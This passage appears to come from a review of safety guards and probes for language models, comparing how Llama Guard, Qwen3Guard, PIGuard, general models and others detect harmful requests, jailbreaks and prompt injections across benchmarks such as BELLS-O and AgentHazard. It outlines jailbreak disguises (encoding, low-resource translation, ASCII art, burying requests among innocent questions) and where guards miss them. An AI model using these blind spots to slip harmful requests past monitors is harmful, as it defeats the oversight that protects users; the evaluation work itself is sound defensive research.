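| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the 2B model imply 16.9. Given a random malicious prompt and a random harmless one, the Llama probe scored the harmless one higher 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on held-out datasets. Testing on the datasets' official test splits did not reveal this drop either. The same probe scored 0.997 on them because they come from the same sources as the training data.

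Losses vary unpredictably between datasets and models, so an average can be misleading. The Llama probe detected 91% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 43% of HarmBench when HarmBench was left out. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% and the Qwen3.5 2B probe detected none. The datasets differ in several ways, including wording and setting, so the test can't separate the effects of these differences.

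One might suspect that the gap comes from datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, where knowing the source gives away the label. Eleven of the 17 are like this. But on the mixed datasets the gap was 12.5 points, which is larger than the overall figure for the same model. (Fomin left out one mixed dataset that is 95% malicious.)

The source of a prompt is certainly easy to read from the activations. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 89.1% of the time. To check whether the probes depended on this information, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. For each feature $j$, Fomin measured how much of its weight in the classifier survived the loss of a dataset:

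$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

The numerator is the feature's weight when dataset $i$ is left out of training, and the denominator is its weight when all the datasets are included. A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A value of 0.1 means most of its apparent usefulness came from a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 scored below 0.5.

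Deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed, changing held-out performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This suggests that information about the dataset overlaps with information about harm, so removing one damages the other.

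Fomin ran other detectors on the same prompts, including Llama Guard and Llama 3.1 8B with a zero-shot question. The probe in this table was not trained on the dataset it was tested on, while Llama Guard is a finished product with its own training data.

| | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | Held-out probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, harmful requests | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
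| Detection, jailbreaks | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Detection, instructions hidden in outside data | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| False-positive rate | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Llama Guard caught nearly every harmful request but missed more than two-thirds of the jailbreaks, which shows that fine-tuned guards can have the same kind of problem as probes. Its score on hidden instructions is harder to interpret, because an instruction to forward an email may not fall under any category in its taxonomy.

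The middle column also weakens the conclusion that asking a general model directly is enough to detect harmful prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B detected more than 99% of them, but those prompts were public and mostly plainly worded. On Fomin's jailbreaks and hidden instructions, the held-out probe did better than the direct question, though with more false alarms. Across four wordings of the question, detection of hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

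### Small classifiers that carried over

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* is the main evidence on the other side. Its IBM team fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 on 18 datasets, removed duplicates, and tested the classifiers on nine datasets not used in training. It also trained a random forest, a much simpler method, on counts of individual words. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and detection rates.

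| Classifier | Detection, familiar | Detection, new | False positives, familiar | False positives, new | F1, familiar | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.57 |

On the new datasets, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.47 and Granite Guardian 3.0 had 0.56. All three small language models scored higher than these two much larger guards. DeBERTa's detection fell by only about five points.

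The drop in F1 looks much worse, partly because harmful prompts made up 3.5% of the new test set, compared with 16% of the familiar one, and precision falls when harm is rarer. Even if DeBERTa's error rates had stayed the same, this would have lowered its F1 from 0.97 to about 0.93. Most of the remaining drop comes from false alarms, because DeBERTa flagged harmless prompts about seven times as often when they came from unfamiliar sources. This would be expected if DeBERTa had partly learned what its harmless training datasets look like.

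The new datasets may also differ less from the training data than they seem to. They contain only 376 harmful prompts, some of which are role-play jailbreaks in a well-known style that the training data also covered. The IBM team suggests that public data covers jailbreaks well, but acknowledges that the data may be too narrow to reveal an advantage that larger models have.

Variety in the training data probably explains some of the difference between these results and the collapse Wang and colleagues found. Their probes on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on two datasets, detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the harmful training set. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on 16 datasets, detected 91%. On HarmBench, Wang's probes detected 7.5% or 29%, and Fomin's detected 43%. Fomin's other datasets could contain prompts that closely resemble AdvBench's, so variety may not explain the whole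 difference.

### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten finished guards, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote with deliberately new wording. Most of the new prompts have familiar aims, such as fraud or data theft, but use the language of business or research. A few are borderline under typical policies, so they also test what a guard counts as harmful.

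Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guards for which Young lists both scores did worse on the new prompts.

The public and new prompt sets aren't directly comparable because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through will therefore score better on the public set without detecting more harm there. Young's totals allow separate estimates of the detection rates, but only as ranges, because they don't show how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard labelled correctly.

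| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

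Qwen3Guard's detection rate falls from about 90% to about a third. The rates for WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also fall a lot. Llama Guard 3's accuracy drops by 26 points, but its detection rate barely changes, because it missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. This is poor advice if taken literally, because a guard that guessed at random would lose no accuracy. Granite Guardian 3.2 detected about half of the harmful prompts in each set and allowed only 66% of the harmless ones. In about 11% of cases it replied to the prompt instead of giving a verdict, and NVIDIA's guard did so in about 14%. Some of those replies contained the harmful material the user had asked for.

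The larger drops have three possible explanations. The guards may have overfitted to the style of public attack prompts. Their developers may have trained them on the test prompts or close copies, since one of the public collections dates from 2022 and 2023. Or the new prompts may be harder. Young favours the first two explanations but acknowledges that the results can't prove that test prompts leaked into training.

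The prompts themselves give good reason to consider difficulty as an explanation. In one of Young's examples, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. Another asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Honest people ask such questions, and a guard that allows them may be following its policy correctly. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but Meta or Alibaba might label the prompts differently. Guards from every developer also missed most of the business-style prompts. Their combined error rate on these was 97%, and the best guard detected only a quarter.

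Difficulty alone can't explain the results, because Qwen3Guard detected more of the public prompts than Granite Guardian 3.3 did but fewer of the new ones. Something specific to Qwen3Guard must be responsible, possibly overfitting, leaked prompts or a policy that is more lenient towards business questions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy also varied least (by one point) across seven formats of the instructions around the prompt, yet dropped most on the new prompts. This is a counterexample to Young's suggestion that a guard whose accuracy stays stable across such changes may generalise better.

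Testing Qwen3Guard on more prompts could help show why its score dropped. If it did badly on public prompts reworded to ask for the same thing just as bluntly, it must have depended on the original wording. If it did well on new prompts as blunt as the public ones, the difficulty of Young's prompts would explain most of the drop. Without such a test, the study is good evidence that public benchmark scores don't predict performance on subtle requests, but weaker evidence about why they don't. The margin of error on the 145 prompts is about eight points, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed.

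### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Agents create a different difficulty, because a harmful result can come from a series of actions that each look reasonable. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks that test this in agents that operate a computer. Each task divides a harmful goal, such as copying out private data, into steps that look like debugging or routine maintenance. The team ran candidate tasks in isolated environments, dropped those that didn't work, and had both language models and people check the rest.

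The guards in the study read the text of the steps and didn't see what an agent did with them. The table gives the share of tasks that each guard flagged as it received more of the steps.

| Guard | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
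| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

A guard that doesn't flag the first step isn't necessarily wrong, since the designers meant each step to look ordinary. But when Qwen2.5-Coder 32B carried out the tasks as an agent, a judge model rated 23% to 34% of its runs as harmful after the first step alone, depending on the agent software, so the guards probably missed some harm that was already present. Even when shown all the steps, the best guard failed to flag nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

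The three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored within 1.3 points of each other. Feng and colleagues conclude that training data, not capacity, limited the guards. This is plausible because all three learned from the same kind of conversational data. The AdaGuard results also support this conclusion, since further training on agents' actions greatly improved Qwen3Guard 8B on a test from the same source.

AgentHazard's guard test included no general model and no policy-adaptive guard, so it can't show whether either would detect more of the harm from the same text. It also had no harmless tasks, so Llama Guard 3's higher score could partly reflect a tendency to flag any technical request. Some of the harm may be impossible to identify from the steps alone, in which case a guard would need to see the agent's commands and the files it opens.

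### Unfamiliar categories and moved lines

Held-out datasets mostly contain familiar harms, so none of these experiments tests a completely new category on its own. The closest evidence comes from DynaBench, which includes rules on matters such as discounts. On those rules, Qwen3Guard 8B did little better than guessing, and training a general model on public safety datasets barely helped. Training thus seems to help a dedicated classifier very little when a new rule is unrelated to the harms it has learned.

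Changing what counts as a violation within a known category is easier than adding a new category, at least for a guard trained to read the rule. Shieldstral did well on its adaptability test, which mostly measures this kind of change. A guard that doesn't use the rule will keep applying the old standard, however well it recognises the harm.

Training on more policies can help a guard with harms it wasn't trained on, but the gain is sometimes small. Training on DynaGuard's varied rules greatly improved a 4B model on DynaBench, while the policies added in UniGuard barely improved a 0.6B guard on the same benchmark. The experiments differ in both model size and data, so they don't show how much variety a small guard would need.

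### What further fine-tuning can undo

An operator who finds a new kind of harm can collect examples and fine-tune the guard again. Inan and colleagues' experiment with ToxicChat showed that this works for the new data, but it didn't measure whether Llama Guard got worse at anything it could do before.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested for such losses by fine-tuning three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords that indicate a refusal.

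| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclear output before | Unclear output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

The researchers attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to specialisation. They think that a guard separates harmful from harmless prompts along a few directions in its activations, and that further training easily overwrites these directions because nothing in the new data preserves them. The measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts in Granite Guardian's activations fell to zero, which fits this account.

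However, this measure is weak. A guard's job is to output a label, and a keyword search for refusals can miss a correct label. This probably explains why the original Llama Guard 3 scored only 5%, and why further training seemed to improve it. The test also used just 20 prompts, so each one changes the score by five points. The keyword search alone can't explain a result as large as Granite Guardian's, but such a complete collapse after fewer than 200 small weight updates could also come from a technical fault in that training run. Repeating the run would help rule this out.

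A second test of WildGuard used four public benchmarks. After the extra training, the attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose on every benchmark and from 9.2% to 17.1% overall. This is better evidence of a real loss, though the loss is far smaller than Granite Guardian's collapse.

Alpaca is also unusually harsh training data for a guard because it trains the model to answer instructions, a habit that safety fine-tuning has to suppress. A forum that retrained its guard on newly labelled posts would keep the guard's usual output format and probably lose less performance.

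Hossain and colleagues' remedy is to penalise changes to the activations along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after the same training was 75%, and WildGuard's attack success rate was 3.6%, lower than before any extra training. The method needs a small set of labelled prompts during training, and it preserves a guard's performance only on the harms those prompts represent. WildGuard's attack success rate for physical harm rose from 0% to 10% under the penalty, which the researchers attribute to too few examples of physical harm. An operator who updates a guard for a new harm should retest it on each of the old ones.

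## Dedicated and general models compared on detection, false alarms, speed and price

Many of the comparisons above came from developers testing their own guards, and few of them measured speed or price. BELLS-O, a benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells a guard, measures detection, false positives, delay and cost. Its latest revision covers 33 systems from 17 developers, up from 28 systems in an earlier version. BELLS-O also qualifies the finding of a 2025 study by Mariaccia and colleagues that general models outscored the products on the market.

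### How the team ran the tests

| Test | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation, inputs | 1,100 | 300 |
| Content moderation, outputs | 1,000 | 300 |
| Jailbreaks, the team's own set | 5,507 | 899 |
| Jailbreaks, BET | 8,233 | 836 |
| Jailbreaks, WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 |
| Jailbreaks, In-the-Wild | 1,364 | none |
| Prompt injection, deepset | 263 | 399 |
| Prompt injection, Malignant | 199 | 1,367 |

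The input test has 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. For most categories, the team wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from public datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt and kept only clear cases, so the false-positive rates don't cover borderline requests. The output test pairs the same prompts with generated answers, but leaves out hate speech because those prompts are mostly statements and the answers add little harm.

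For its own jailbreak set, the team disguised 720 plain prompts with 13 techniques, such as encoding the text, translating it into a language with little training data, or hiding the request in a list of innocent questions. BET, an outside tool, can combine several such techniques in one prompt. A harmless request still counts as harmless when it is disguised with a jailbreak technique.

Each dedicated guard received its input in its own format. Every general model received the same short instruction to answer 0 or 1, similar to the one in the 2025 study, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The team also tried two longer instructions on four of the models, and the table shows the resulting accuracy on the input test.

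| Model | Short instruction | Policy-style instruction | Policy-style, with the 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Giving every model the same prompt is fair, but it doesn't show each model at its best. An operator who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a guard would find the better prompt and gain ten points, so the Claude results on content moderation are too low. Surprisingly, naming the categories didn't help more, even though the test set follows exactly those categories.

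The team ran nearly every system five times on content moderation. Each system's accuracy barely changed between runs (standard deviation at most 0.74 points), so most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. It ran the jailbreak and injection tests only once.

### Content moderation

For each test, the table lists the system with the highest detection rate and any others in the top five that don't differ significantly from it. Prices are per 1,000 prompts, and the figures in brackets are for processing many prompts at once.

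| Test | System | Kind | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 ($0.004) |
| Inputs | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Inputs | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |
| Outputs | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
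| Outputs | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Dedicated | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 ($0.011) |
| Outputs | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| Outputs | gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| Outputs | PolyGuard-Qwen | Dedicated | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 ($0.003) |

To decide whether two systems differ, the team used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts on which they disagree. If $b$ is the number of harmful prompts that only the first system caught and $c$ the number that only the second caught, the test statistic is:

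$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

On inputs, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 40 prompts that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. The test statistic for this difference is 4.06, and two equally good systems would produce a value at least that large about 4.4% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but the team made ten comparisons among the top five systems. With more comparisons, at least one is more likely to pass by chance, so the team divided the threshold by ten, to 0.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

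PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both detected 92.9% of harmful inputs, but only PolyGuard-Qwen differs significantly from Qwen3Guard 8B. Significance here depends on how each model's disagreements with Qwen3Guard split, which the averages don't show. Qwen3Guard caught 34 harmful inputs that PolyGuard-Qwen missed, while PolyGuard-Qwen caught 12 that Qwen3Guard missed. For Ministral, the split was 46 to 25.

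Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b isn't significant after correcting for ten comparisons, but it may still be real. Before the correction, the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.1 to 3.0 points. Qwen3Guard is therefore probably slightly better on this test, but not by enough to matter to most operators.

An operator learns very little about a guard's detection rate from whether it is a dedicated or a general model. The two classes look equal only when their best models are compared. Among the dedicated guards, Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4% of harmful inputs and ShieldGemma 2B detected 18.3%. Among the general models, GPT-5.2 detected 89.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.0% and gpt-oss-20b 61.9%.

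The harmful inputs that GPT-5.2 missed were mostly hate speech and self-harm prompts. It caught 64% of the hate speech and 67% of the self-harm prompts, compared with 85% and 91% for Qwen3Guard 8B. A general model asked to identify "harmful" messages without a policy may treat a suicidal person's message as a call for help rather than as harmful. On outputs, where the answer itself contains the dangerous advice, GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the self-harm cases.

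The smaller gpt-oss model returned no usable verdict on about 20% of the inputs, mostly because it refused to engage with them. The policy-adaptive gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI fine-tuned from the same model, failed to give a verdict on only 0.6% and detected 89.0% of the harmful inputs with no false positives. This supports the argument that safety training is worth doing even if it only improves the output format.

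### A general model with three billion parameters

Ministral 3B has fewer than half the parameters of Qwen3Guard 8B and no special training as a guard, but its detection rate is not significantly different. A general model can therefore match dedicated ones on detection at a smaller size, at least on plain requests in familiar categories. In Mistral's own experiment, by contrast, a 3B Ministral model without safety training never flagged anything. That failure probably had more to do with the test format or the model version than with an inability to recognise harm.

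Ministral 3B's high detection rate comes with false alarms. It flagged about 5 of 300 harmless prompts, too few to distinguish it clearly from the other models. It also flagged about 21 of 300 harmless answers, while Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, Ministral 3B would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag about 680 harmless ones, for a precision of 12%.

Qwen3Guard's precision in the same deployment is harder to estimate because the benchmark has too few harmless prompts to distinguish a very good guard from a decent one. The model raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, it would raise 129 false alarms in the deployment, and its precision would be 43%.

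Dedicated training also works for even smaller models. Qwen3Guard 0.6B detected 92.7% of harmful inputs and 92.8% of harmful outputs, with a false-positive rate of 0.7% on both. An operator who wants a tiny guard for these categories has little reason to choose a general model such as Ministral 3B, unless they also want to use it for other tasks or reword its instructions.

### What the speed and price figures mean

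The median dedicated guard was about five times as fast as the median general model on content moderation. Part of that gap is network delay, because all the general models ran on their providers' servers, while most of the dedicated guards ran on a local GPU. Among the systems reached over the internet, the dedicated guards were still about three times as fast. Most of them took 0.21 to 0.34 seconds, and the general models had a median of 0.91 to 0.99 seconds.

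Small size probably accounts for much of the remaining speed difference. Ministral 3B took 0.43 seconds, including network time, and outputs a single digit, so it might be as fast as Qwen3Guard 8B on the same local GPU. Waibl's team didn't test this.

The dedicated Qwen3Guard 8B is the most expensive of the three input leaders when it handles one prompt at a time. The team rented a GPU at $2.39 an hour, so the 0.19 seconds needed for each prompt costs about $0.00013, or $0.13 per 1,000 prompts. The list price of gpt-oss-120b already reflects the savings a provider makes by spreading its hardware costs over many customers' requests.

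An operator with heavy traffic can also process prompts in batches. Running 512 prompts together on a cheaper GPU brought Qwen3Guard 8B down to an average of 10.3 milliseconds per prompt and $0.004 per 1,000 prompts. But each prompt has to wait for its whole batch, which takes about five seconds (512 × 10.3 milliseconds). An operator therefore can't get both the 0.19-second response time and the $0.004 price, though a smaller batch would be a compromise.

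A general model is cheaper when traffic is light. A GPU at $2.39 an hour costs about $57 a day even when idle, while checking 10,000 messages a day with gpt-oss-120b would cost about 64 cents. The price of a guard therefore depends much more on message volume and hosting than on whether the model is dedicated or general. Among the leading models, GPT-5.2 is unusually expensive at $0.95 per 1,000 outputs, with no measurable gain in detection.

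### Jailbreaks reverse the result

On the jailbreak tests, the median false-positive rate on disguised harmless prompts was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. The general models also had a higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets. The delays and prices in this table are averages over the jailbreak and injection datasets.

| System | Kind | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds | Price per 1,000 |
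|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.049 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | $0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 | $0.941 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.105 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 74.4% | 29.3% | 0.44 | $0.039 |
| PIGuard | Dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.066 |
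| LLM Guard | Dedicated | 63.4% | 50.4% | 0.02 | $0.013 |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate because it flags nearly every prompt written in a jailbreak format. It also flagged 20.3% of the harmless prompts in the content moderation test, which were not written in that format.

The results by attack technique fit the idea that dedicated detectors respond to how an attack looks. For harmful requests buried among innocent questions, where nothing looked like a typical jailbreak, the median dedicated detector caught about 6% and the median general model about 90%. For translations into languages with little training data, the rates were 17% and 80%.

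The median general model caught only 10% of harmful requests drawn in ASCII art, where rows of keyboard characters form the letters. Among dedicated models, PIGuard caught 90% of these prompts and LLM Guard caught 100%, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ASCII art, respectively.

The false-positive rates are less reliable than the detection rates. BET's 836 harmless prompts are all disguised versions of one sentence, so they are a poor sample of harmless requests in general. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 13% of the harmless prompts in the team's own set and 29% in WildJailbreak, compared with 8% and 32% for GPT-5.2. Its average false-positive rate looks far worse than GPT-5.2's only because of BET. Its main weakness is detection, since it caught fewer than one in five harmful prompts in the team's own set.

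A larger caveat is that Waibl and colleagues ran each dedicated system only on the task it was mainly built for, so Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and WildGuard, which did so well on content moderation, were not tested on the jailbreak sets. The reversal was therefore found only between general models and five specialised attack detectors, and it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would beat Qwen3Guard 8B on disguised harmful requests. Llama Guard's poor result on jailbreaks in Fomin's test suggests that it would, but WildGuard, which was trained on jailbreaks, might have done much better than the five detectors.

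### Prompt injection and the role of a stable taxonomy

The order reverses again on prompt injection, with dedicated models ahead. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of injections with a false-positive rate of 14.4%, and PIGuard detected 92.1% with a false-positive rate of only 0.3%. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 69.2%.

Most of that gap comes from the deepset dataset, where PIGuard detected 85.2% and GPT-5.2 only 36.5%. On Malignant, PIGuard detected 99.0% and GPT-5.2 detected 96.0%. Many of deepset's injections ask for something harmless, and the general models had to say whether a prompt was harmful. If a prompt says to ignore earlier orders and write a poem, a model that answers "no" is correct, but the test counts it as a miss. The team acknowledges that asking the models about injections instead might narrow the gap.

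Waibl and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to how closely a task follows a stable taxonomy. Categories such as weapons and self-harm change slowly, and a plain request for poison looks much like the thousands of others in a guard's training data. Fine-tuning can teach a guard to recognize such requests well, so general ability adds little. General ability matters more for jailbreaks because attackers can always invent new disguises.

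The explanation is plausible and agrees with what happened to fine-tuned guards on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't account for the prompt injection results unless injections are more uniform than jailbreaks. The way messages are labeled may explain more. In the jailbreak tests, the correct label depends on what the user wants, regardless of the message's form, while in the injection tests the form makes the message an attack. Detectors that respond to form will therefore do badly on the jailbreak tests and well on the injection tests.

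### Newer and larger general models

The team compared six pairs of general models from the same developers on the jailbreak tests. The last column, which is not in the paper, subtracts the change in the false-positive rate from the change in the detection rate. This roughly measures whether the newer or larger model separates harmful from harmless prompts better.

| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Change in detection rate | Change in false-positive rate | Difference |
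|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 | +13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | −7.0 | −10.5 | +3.5 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 | +13.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 | +14.9 |

Five of the six newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms, but only gpt-oss-120b detected many more attacks. Waibl and colleagues conclude that greater capability reduces false alarms but not missed attacks. The raw rates fit that conclusion, but part of the pattern could come from models flagging fewer prompts overall. This seems to be true of GPT-5.4, whose detection rate fell about as much as its false alarm rate. Ministral 14B's detection rate fell much less than its false alarm rate, so it is probably better at telling attacks from harmless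 prompts.

Refusals complicate two of the pairs. The smaller gpt-oss model gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the jailbreak and injection prompts. If its written refusals count as flags, the larger model's lead in detection falls from 18.5 points to 11.1. Safety classifiers on Anthropic's service blocked nearly 4,000 of the roughly 21,000 prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the team counted each block as a flag. Without the blocks, the model's false-positive rate drops from 14.4% to 3.5%. An operator who rents a general model as a guard may therefore also be getting a dedicated classifier.

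### When a model grades its own family's writing

In the team's first run, Ministral 3B came first by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of harmful inputs. The team was suspicious because it had generated 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts with an uncensored version of another Mistral model. It had a different model paraphrase those prompts and reran the test. Ministral 3B's detection rate fell to about 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

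A drop of 3 points over 1,100 prompts is about 33 prompts. Only the 380 generated prompts had changed, so Ministral's detection rate on those must have fallen by nearly 9 points. Waibl and colleagues think that a model leaves statistical traces in its writing that related models can detect. It is unclear how this leads to a correct verdict, since Ministral 3B had no training on the test and can't have learned to associate Mistral's style with harm. Perhaps a model recognises the intent of a request more easily in wording like its own.

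A small follow-up experiment gives this some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an innocent story about a boy on a bicycle, once after summarising a sensitive topic such as atomic weapons and once with no such lead-in. The team then asked a fresh copy of the model which story seemed more threatening, and it picked the story that followed the sensitive topic in all ten scenarios. When the lead-in was about bananas, it did no better than chance. The effect was weaker with Sonnet 4.6, and the team presents the experiment as exploratory.

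Paraphrasing seems to have removed most of the advantage on inputs. Ministral 3B still detected 4.9 points more of the generated prompts than of the others, but the median system also detected 2.8 points more, and the margin of error on each gap is at least 3 points. The team can't make the same comparison on outputs because every answer is generated, so Ministral 3B's first place there, at 96.1%, deserves some caution.

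Choosing prompts may introduce a similar bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 selected which generated prompts to keep, and the two Claude models have the largest gaps, at 19.6 points for Haiku and 12.2 for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku may have favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models. Alternatively, weak systems may benefit most from easy prompts, since OpenAI's moderation service, which is unrelated to Claude, has the next largest gap at 9.9 points. Anyone who builds a guard benchmark with generated text should ideally report these gaps and leave models related to the generator out of the ranking.

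### What the results can document under the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. The code's safety chapter names four systemic risks, three of which match categories in the benchmark: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which a test of content filters can't measure. The benchmark's other eight categories come from existing lists of harms.

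| System | CBRN | Cyber | Harmful manipulation | All 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 100% | 99.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Ministral 3B | 95.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 94.8% | 89.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88.0% | 90.0% | 38.0% | 74.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77.4% | 86.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% |

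These are detection rates on inputs. GPT-5.2 detects about as much as the best models on the three categories the code covers, because most of its misses are in hate speech and self-harm. OpenAI's moderation service does reasonably well on weapons and cyber attacks but misses most manipulation prompts. Each category has only 100 prompts, so even Qwen3Guard's perfect score on weapons could come from a true rate of 96%.

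Few deployers have to document any of this under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter is relevant to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them. The Commission says this affects only a small number of companies. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* includes filtering and continuous monitoring among the safety measures. A provider could use results like those in this section as evidence for its filters, and a smaller deployer could use them to justify its choice of guard to customers or auditors.

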